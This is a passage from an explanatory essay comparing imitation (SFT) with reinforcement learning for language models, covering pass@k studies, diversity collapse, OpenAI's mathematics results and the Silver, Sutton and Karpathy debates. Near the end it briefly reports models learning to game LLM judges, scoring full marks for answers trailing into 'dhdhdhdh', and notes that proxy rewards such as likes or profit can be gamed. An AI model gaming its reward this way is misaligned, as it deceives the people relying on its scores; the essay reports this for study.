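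The final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and somewhat better at programming. Results in mathematics were mixed, with R1-Zero still nearly ten points ahead on CNMO. Guo and colleagues also found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly reduced its performance. Making the reasoning readable for people may therefore have reduced R1's performance, although R1 and R1-Zero differ in too many ways to measure the effect from these scores.

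### Copying answers against practising

The training of R1-Zero and R1 differed in too many ways to allow a clean comparison between imitation and reward. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

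One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. With a jack, 2, 3 and 4, for example, 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 is correct under the old rule, but under the new rule one correct answer is 4 × (11 − 3 − 2). The other task was to navigate a city from written instructions. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

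Each task had one version in text and another with images. These are the results under the new rules, as the share of games solved for the cards and the share of correct steps for navigation:

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
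| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model worse at every task under the new rules, while reinforcement learning made it better. The same happened when only the pictures changed. In cities other than New York, a model scored 16.7% before training on New York routes, 77.8% after training on them with reinforcement learning, and 11.1% after training on them with SFT.

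The title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* overstates the results on the card game, where reinforcement learning gained only three or four points and the model still failed most of the time. The method also gave the model several tries at each problem, with feedback from a checking program between tries. Much of the benefit depended on revising answers after this feedback, since the gain on new rules was about 6 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one.

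Reinforcement learning also needed imitation in this experiment. Without the initial SFT, the base model rambled and didn't give answers that the program could mark, so it never improved. With too much SFT, the model became fixed on the old rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't restore it. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding that SFT mainly helps later reinforcement learning when the base model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong. That would explain why DeepSeek could skip SFT with a much more capable base model.

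### Imitation does better with other demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and found the same failure, but they traced it to the prompts. The rule never changed in the training data, so a model could ignore it without scoring worse. They then gave the model the new rule but marked its answers by the old one. In most cases it scored about as well as it had in training, so it could still play the game but was ignoring the new rule.

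When Lin and colleagues varied the rule during training, models trained with SFT did well on rules they had never seen. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the researchers similarly replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words that the prompt defined. This variation was not enough for harder versions of the tasks, such as five cards instead of four or a larger grid with two boxes, but the model improved a lot on those when the demonstrations included reasoning as well as answers. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks.

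Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, objected that such comparisons often give reinforcement learning more data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using eight attempts per problem for reinforcement learning and one correct solution per problem for SFT, and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT scored lower. SFT nearly caught up when it used about 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had produced. It matched reinforcement learning when they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, which gave both methods the same total number of attempts.

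Hou and colleagues think the larger collections help because they include more of the rarely used methods for solving a problem. They had another model label the methods in the solutions. It found 138, and larger collections covered more of them. Their explanation is plausible, but part of the gap they set out to explain may have had little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the model scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning but only 1.1% after SFT on traces from the larger Qwen3-14B. Guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model was probably failing to state its answers in a form the test could score.

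Other work also finds that the result depends on how researchers carry out SFT. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance on unfamiliar tasks first falls during training on long reasoning traces, then recovers and eventually passes that of the base model. Researchers who stop training early can mistake the dip for the final result. Stronger models learned procedures that carried over to other subjects, even from traces about a simple arithmetic game, while weaker ones mostly copied the long-winded style. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models that process images, but attributes it to the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

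These papers make a good case that the imitation loss doesn't force a model to memorise, but they are much weaker evidence for human demonstrations. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning traces from a model that had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The best mixture in the study by Hou and colleagues took 90% of its solutions from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the rest from Qwen3-14B. SFT could match reinforcement learning because it was an effective way to pass on solutions that reinforcement learning had already found.

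### Problems that no person had solved

AIME questions and card games have answers that people already know. To test the highest of the three caps, what any human can do, a model has to attempt problems that no one has solved. Open problems in mathematics are the best available substitute for the five problems that nobody can solve in the hundred-problem example.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that they fall into 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

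Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, so mathematicians probably did not steer the model towards the solutions step by step. Exceptions to the standard procedure included a result about the Riemann zeta function whose write-up a person edited for readability.

Two months later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture stated that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, so a single exception refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released six papers, dated December 4, that claim infinitely many exceptions. OpenAI also released a proof of one exception in the language Lean, and Lean's checker accepted it.

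A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it can provide a reward for mathematics that is nearly as exact as the one in Go. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct. With a checker, a model can practise on proofs too, but someone still has to state each problem in a form the checker can read.

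The model found a result that mathematicians had not, but it drew heavily on tools they had built and published. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison, a former research mathematician, describes two routes to the result in OpenAI's papers. One uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, and follows a research programme that Morrison had helped to develop. The proof in Lean takes the other route.

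A model that began with human text can therefore surpass everyone who wrote it. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that demonstrations cap a model, which is that early imitation permanently limits it to the human level. AlphaGo Master had already shown this for Go, and the mathematical results extend it to a field that people have worked on for centuries and where the model started from their writing.

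It is harder to tell which part of the training made these proofs possible. In the Go experiment, DeepMind trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and one on self-play, and compared them. OpenAI has not published the training details that would allow a similar comparison. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is an obvious candidate, but pretraining on more of the mathematical literature and longer reasoning on each problem could also have contributed. An imitator might even produce some of these proofs by combining published ideas that no one had combined before, although the small model that had to combine two experts' facts often failed.

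According to Constantin, an independent panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. That information would show how much work a proof took, but not how the model learned to find it. To find that out, someone would have to give the same problems and computing budget to a copy of the model from before its reinforcement learning.

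## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among old ones

Researchers have tested smaller models on the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. Before this training, a model's abilities come from imitating text. If reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to produce correct solutions it could already find, it brings the model closer to the limit set by that text without raising it. If the trained model finds solutions that were previously out of its reach, training has raised the limit. A higher score on single attempts fits both explanations, so researchers let both versions of the model try each problem many times.

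### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Take a base model that solves every problem 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves half the problems 90% of the time and the rest never, so its pass@1 is 45% and its pass@256 is 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but with 35 or more attempts the base model solves more of the problems.

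Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those picks without a correct attempt. If one of ten attempts is correct, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

### The base model catches up

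In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they mainly tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and questions about images.

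The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

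| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in single attempts came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss at 256 attempts came later.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model better at finding solutions the base model already had, and adds no fundamentally new ones. The lists of solved problems fit this conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high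 a probability as the likelier of its own solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead starts from the successes, examining 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right after training. Before training, the model got them all wrong when it always chose the most probable token. When its answers were sampled, it solved every problem within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of single samples were correct. Verma reports that the curves cross for the newer Qwen3-14B, but this is weak evidence because pass@64 fell by only one problem in 30.

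Even if reinforcement learning only selects among the base model's existing abilities, it has much to select from. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms on new olympiad-level problems. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts).

### Why training narrows a model

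A model learns nothing from a problem under GRPO when every attempt fails. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, all eight attempts in a batch will fail 99.2% of the time. Training therefore works mostly on problems the model can already solve, where it tends to favour the most common solution.

A model might solve a certain kind of problem by algebra in 20% of attempts and by drawing a diagram in 2%. Both methods are correct, but training reinforces algebra ten times as often. Since the probabilities add up to 1, making algebra more likely also tends to make the diagram less likely, and the next batch contains even more algebra. This does no harm on problems that algebra solves, but it makes the model less likely to solve a later problem that needs a diagram.

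In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this process and point out that penalties work differently. When training makes a wrong attempt less likely, the freed probability spreads over the alternatives roughly in proportion to how likely they already were, so a rare method can keep its share. Their algorithm penalises wrong attempts more heavily than it rewards correct ones, and gives the smallest rewards on problems the model nearly always solves. But penalties alone remove mistakes without indicating a solution, so they help only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability.

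Yue and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the contrast with Go. AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves, but random tokens almost never form a correct proof, so a language model has to start with imitation. Imitation keeps its attempts close to familiar text. The few that stray far are usually nonsense, so training suppresses them.

Part of the narrowing is a loss of randomness, which a higher sampling temperature can restore. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better over many attempts but still fell short of the base model.

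### Problems gained and problems lost

Defenders of reinforcement learning replied that ordinary training runs are too short and do too little to preserve variety. In a 2025 project called ProRL, a team led by Mingjie Liu at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. Like DeepSeek, the team periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty. They reported that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

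Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared two ProRL models with their starting model question by question. Liu and three other members of the ProRL team were among the co-authors. They allowed at least 1,024 attempts per question and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. This is how the second ProRL model did on 3,404 questions:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models found a correct answer | 2,388 |
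| Only the trained model did | 48 |
| Only the starting model did | 175 |
| Neither did | 793 |

Some of the gains look real, since the first ProRL model stayed ahead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts. But only 9 of the second model's 48 new successes were in mathematics. The most striking improvement was in reliability. On one hard version of a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the success rate on single attempts from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

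All eight trained models in the study lost more questions than they gained. The two models with 14 billion parameters each lost only 23 of 2,950 questions, while one gained 8 and the other gained 16. A model that very rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of attempts and not in the next, so differences this small are weak evidence of harm.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in the total can hide real gains. "Diversity collapse" is the common name for the pattern in which pass@1 rises and pass@k falls at large k. Their explanation starts from how much pass@k improves when p rises slightly, which is

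k · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

times the rise. With k at 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it is about 0.0000000000004. One success in eight attempts therefore suggests that pass@256 has no room left to improve on that problem. Ordinary training keeps working on such problems anyway, and each update can make other solutions rarer.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems from three other test sets. After two passes, it solved 70 of them at least once. After 20 passes, it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

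Many of the 70 gains could be luck. If a model's chance of solving a problem hasn't changed, a single success is as likely to fall in the later 256 attempts as in the earlier ones, but five successes would all fall in the later half only 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 70 problems had five or more successes, so there is firm evidence of new abilities on only a few problems. The evidence for losses is somewhat firmer, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

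A second experiment is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a method that, unlike GRPO, penalises such attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two harder test sets they used for this. That still doesn't prove that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because a model can often fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. If it has a 90% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will fail eight times in a row 93% of the time.

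Their full method gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. It kept pass@256 level with the base model's or slightly above it on three test sets, and raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a difference of three problems. Single attempts improved too, for example from 28.5% to 37.1% on a set of olympiad problems, though standard GRPO reached 39.6% there. The results show that much of the narrowing is avoidable, but they are weaker evidence that the model learned to solve many problems the base model could not. Stopping training early also limits the narrowing. Between the fifth and twentieth pass of ordinary training, average pass@1 on two of the test sets rose by 0.4 points while pass@256 fell by 4.6.

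### Solutions from outside the model

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, a form of imitation, did raise the whole curve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from traces by DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Wu and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning by training the same base model on the same problems with each method. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher on single attempts, at 40.8% to SFT's 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and reinforcement learning 55.2%.

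This is the reverse of Karpathy's argument, since demonstrations expanded what the model could solve and reward didn't. DAIL's gains over many attempts support this, because they came from expert solutions. But a demonstration can do that only if a person or another model already has the solution. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 passes on that model's abilities, which leaves open how a model with no stronger teacher could improve.

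A curriculum can combine the two kinds of training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeated three steps three times:

1. Sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
2. Choose 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it doesn't solve at all. A stronger model writes solutions to these 20, and the student trains on them by imitation.
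3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but also enough solvable ones to provide a reward.

The teacher's solutions are meant to help the model occasionally solve problems it would otherwise always fail, so that reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, a much better ratio of gains to losses than in the studies of ordinary training.

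The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues compared the whole procedure only with the base models and ordinary RLVR, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the reward. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved 15.2% of MATH500 on single attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. The reasoning model was probably running out of space or failing to present its answers properly, and training may have partly fixed these problems instead of improving its mathematics.

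### Whether a model can leave its support

There is also a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning can't create anything new. Under a KL penalty, the best policy in both RLHF and RLVR multiplies each text's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a text that starts at zero stays there. Training also can't reinforce a text that the model never samples.

The argument is valid, but its premise is false for language models. The function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can produce any finite text unless the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens. Almost no text lies outside the model's support, so the argument rules out very little.

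Wu and colleagues therefore replace the theoretical limit with a practical one. If the correct solutions to a problem have a combined probability of s, then n attempts include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is far below 1/n, all n attempts will almost certainly fail, which leaves training no success to reinforce. The limit depends on the number of attempts, so it differs between a developer who samples 16 and one who samples 16,000 from the same base model. Training can also raise s from a negligible value to a useful one without adding any solution that the base model could not already produce.

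For example, a solution may depend on ten choices, each of which the base model gets right 10% of the time. The model would find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never, even though it can already do each step. If training on easier problems, each needing only one or two of these choices, raised its accuracy on each choice to 80%, it would succeed in about one attempt in nine.

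In Go, AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol had a low but nonzero probability under the network trained on human games. A game that no human could play may consist entirely of moves that some human might have made. Even if reinforcement learning only selects among familiar steps, the model isn't limited to the skill of the people who supplied them.

### Tasks with many steps

The best evidence that such combinations occur in practice comes from agents, which are models that act repeatedly and receive a response after each action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents before and after reinforcement learning on programming, tool use, database queries and a game about crossing a frozen lake. The trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, unlike the trained models in most of the mathematics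 studies.

Given the same situation, a trained 4-billion-parameter model chose a better next action than the base model in only 46.8% of cases in programming and 42.8% in the lake game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the decision, the trained model did better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. It had become good at recovering from errors, a skill ordinary demonstrations often fail to teach. Because recovery takes time, the trained model's advantage shrank when few steps were allowed, and on some tasks the base model did better.

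On another set of tasks, Zhu and colleagues measured how likely the trained model's behaviour was under the base model. Individual actions were nearly as likely as the base model's own, but whole successful sequences were vastly more likely under the trained model than under the base model. That gap partly reflects length rather than new ability, because the sequences include the reasoning text, and slight changes of wording add up over thousands of tokens.

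*KARL* (2026) reports similar results for an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of training, the agent scored higher with two attempts than the base model did with 16. It also solved some questions that the base model had failed all 16 times, although the developers had removed those questions from its training. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether training added abilities, because in mathematics the base model often overtook the trained one only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

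### What a rare success is worth

All these comparisons treat one correct answer among many as proof that a model can solve a problem. At large k, some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Most rare successes were therefore genuine, although the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results support this too, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of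 tests. Luck is a bigger concern in Wu and colleagues' mathematics results, because they used up to 8,192 attempts and accepted answers without checking the reasoning.

It is harder to decide whether a model has an ability if it succeeds only once in thousands of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would form a correct solution. Any cutoff on the number of attempts is partly arbitrary, and they defend theirs by saying that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical to run.

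A better criterion is whether anyone could find the correct attempt among the others. If a model gives 1,000 answers and only one is right, a user who can't check them can't pick it out, and taking the most common answer doesn't help because the right one is rare. A program that checks proofs, however, can find the one valid proof in 1,000 attempts. For tasks with a reliable check, a base model's rare successes are therefore a usable ability that training can destroy. For other tasks they are of little use until training makes them common, so the gain in pass@1 is what matters.

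### Where the two sides agree

The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides accept that ordinary RLVR makes a model much more reliable, that the base model could already solve most of what the trained model solves, and that training often loses some rarer solutions. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training, better exploration and agents that interact with an environment might get past the base model's limits. Chen and colleagues accept that the trained model can solve fewer problems in total, and object only to the inference that it has learned nothing new.

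The two sides also agree that reward can't teach a model much about a problem it never solves. The model needs a first success, which can come from many more attempts, easier problems that teach the missing steps, feedback during the task, or a solution the model didn't write.

Researchers still disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning can add when no stronger teacher is available. The mathematics comparisons here that allowed more than a hundred attempts per problem all used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly tested them on problems the base model could already solve, so they are weak evidence about the much larger systems that have proved new theorems.

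## The case for and against giving up human demonstrations

Developers now train models first on human text and then with reward. David Silver, a lead researcher on DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, who invented several of reinforcement learning's main methods, want training to rely much more on reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and that this experience will far exceed the human data in today's systems.

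### The era of experience

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but the supply of human data is limited. Developers have used most of the sources that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries can't be in the data, because nobody has made them yet.
3. Further progress therefore needs a source of data that improves as the agent does. A fixed procedure for writing synthetic examples won't do, because a strong agent will outgrow it.
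4. An agent's own experience meets this condition, since a better agent reaches new situations and sees what happens in them.
5. The reward also has to come from what happens. If an expert scores an action before anyone knows its result, the agent can't learn strategies that the expert undervalues.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then used reinforcement learning and a proof checker to generate a hundred million more. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The example supports a smaller role for demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a program can do without them, because AlphaProof still started from human proofs.

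The claim about the supply of data is the least well supported. Silver and Sutton write that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing" but cite no measurement of it. They also go too far in saying that agents trained in the current way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". A model can combine facts that no one person knew, though the small model researchers tested on this often failed.

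The point about reward is stronger. Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" if it comes from the agent's environment, which can include people. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that it will taste good is judging it in advance, as raters do in RLHF. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it tasted good is measuring a consequence. Both are human judgements, but only the eater's can produce a high reward for a recipe that experts would have rejected.

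To build a general assistant on such rewards, they suggest a network that turns a user's goal into a combination of measurements. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the goal is to get fitter, or on exam results if it is to learn Spanish. The user's satisfaction would adjust the network over time, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

These measurements are still proxies. Beta blockers lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter, and practising on past exam papers can raise a student's Spanish score more than it improves their Spanish. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals even includes likes, sales and profit. Few of the signals on their list are the goal itself, as winning was in Go.

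Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). By September 2026 it was valued at $5 billion and planned to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Silver's reasons are partly scientific. In a talk in Heidelberg that Physics World covered, Silver said that giving a machine the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. That could be true even if human data is the quickest way to build a useful system.

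### Sutton's objections to starting with imitation

Sutton took a stronger position in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the interview *Richard Sutton* what language models lack. He said these models learn what a person did in a given situation. In his view, they can predict what people would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.

Patel suggested that human text at least provides a good starting point, because it lets a model get some answers right and then learn from reward. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a starting belief has to be about something the learner can later check. In ordinary conversation, the model gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and in Sutton's view there is no right thing to say because the model has no goal.

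This fairly describes a model that only imitates, but not one that later trains on problems with checkable answers. When Patel brought up language models' gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. Given that concession, the argument shows that a model needs a goal and feedback at some point, but not that starting with human text is a mistake.

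Sutton also argued that psychologists know of basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". An infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but nobody shows it which muscles to move. Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Seal hunting has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

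The infant hears a result and has to discover the actions that produce it, whereas behaviour cloning gives a language model the actions themselves, token by token. This difference makes copying easier for the model, but it isn't evidence that copying does harm.

The third argument comes from Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that methods with human knowledge built in eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice it always has been. He guessed that researchers become attached to that knowledge and stop looking for something better.

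In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel borrows AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary step between water wheels and solar panels. Patel also notes that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started with human games. He concludes that at a large enough scale, human data stops helping much but isn't necessarily harmful. The results in Go fit this conclusion better than they fit Sutton's claim.

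Patel is less convincing when he describes imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token attempts, in which the model is rewarded for guessing each token well. Sutton had already answered this in the interview by pointing out that predicting tokens doesn't influence them. During imitation, the next token comes from the document whatever the model guessed.

In 2026 Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. This criticism also applies to current reinforcement learning, because a model trained on mathematics problems with an answer key stops learning when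 developers release it, even if its training involved little imitation.

### Pretraining in place of evolution

A month later, in *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel asked why machines shouldn't learn everything from scratch, and Karpathy gave a different account of animals. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, too soon to have learned this by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of the ability. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution on a computer, but developers can train models to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy calls this "crappy evolution", a practical way to get a system to the point where reinforcement learning can work.

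At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on a project called Universe, in which agents learned to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents were not built on a language model. An agent that pressed keys more or less at random almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build the same kind of agent on top of a language model, and it works much better.

Patel objected that evolution must mainly have supplied a way of learning rather than knowledge, because about three gigabytes of DNA can't describe every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general procedures, such as learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back by leading them to rely on memory, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Even this defence of human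 text therefore treats it as a means of developing general procedures.

Human text is also more varied than text written by models. Karpathy says that ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. If a model writes ten reflections on a book chapter, each looks sensible, but they are all nearly the same. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. This is a stronger argument against replacing human text with synthetic text than against learning from experience, because a real environment's responses contain information that didn't come from the model.

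### One reward for thousands of tokens

Karpathy's main complaint about reinforcement learning is that a model learns very little from each attempt, which he calls "sucking supervision through a straw". Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens on a problem and gets the right answer. Training then makes all 20,000 more likely in that context, including those the model spent on a wrong idea before giving it up.

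Information theory makes it possible to measure the straw. If a model succeeds with probability p, finding out whether an attempt succeeded provides on average

H = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.84 bits for the apple problem with 4 successes in 15, and 0.08 bits when one attempt in 100 succeeds. Spread over 20,000 tokens, even a full bit comes to only 0.00005 bits per token.

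Demonstrations contain far more information than rewards. Before training, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 nats (about 1.24 bits) per token on the human solutions to the MATH problems. At that rate, a 400-token solution contains about 500 bits that the model couldn't predict. But many of those bits concern the author's choice of words, and training on them gives the model no information about whether the solution is right. A reward provides at most one bit, but it indicates whether the attempt worked.

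The reward is also a noisy guide to which steps helped. If a check raised the chance of success from 40% to 44%, it would take about 1,200 attempts with the check and 1,200 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. A person who has solved a problem reviews the work and decides which parts were useful. Karpathy knew of nothing equivalent in the language models of the time.

Scoring each step separately would help, but it requires a way to score partial solutions. Laboratories have tried using language models as judges, but the models being trained learn to produce bad answers that the judges score highly. Karpathy describes a case in which a model got full marks for answers that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".

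He doesn't want developers to return to imitation. He considers reinforcement learning "terrible" but everything before it much worse, because reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert's solution and can find solutions that no human would have thought of. According to The Decoder, he expects its use to grow substantially but thinks that real breakthroughs will require other ways of learning. He suggests, for example, that a model could store lessons as text in its prompt instead of changing its parameters.

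When the only feedback is a reward at the end of each attempt, training takes many attempts, but this doesn't cap what the model can learn. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved enormously over about 5.3 million attempts. The problem is much worse when each attempt takes a long time. Patel gives the example of a founder who learns after ten years whether her business has succeeded. Silver and Sutton want agents to pursue goals over months or years, where a final reward would arrive just as rarely. They propose that the agent also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. The agent can then use every observation to correct its predictions, so it can learn throughout a ten-year task instead of only at the end.

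### Tasks without an answer key

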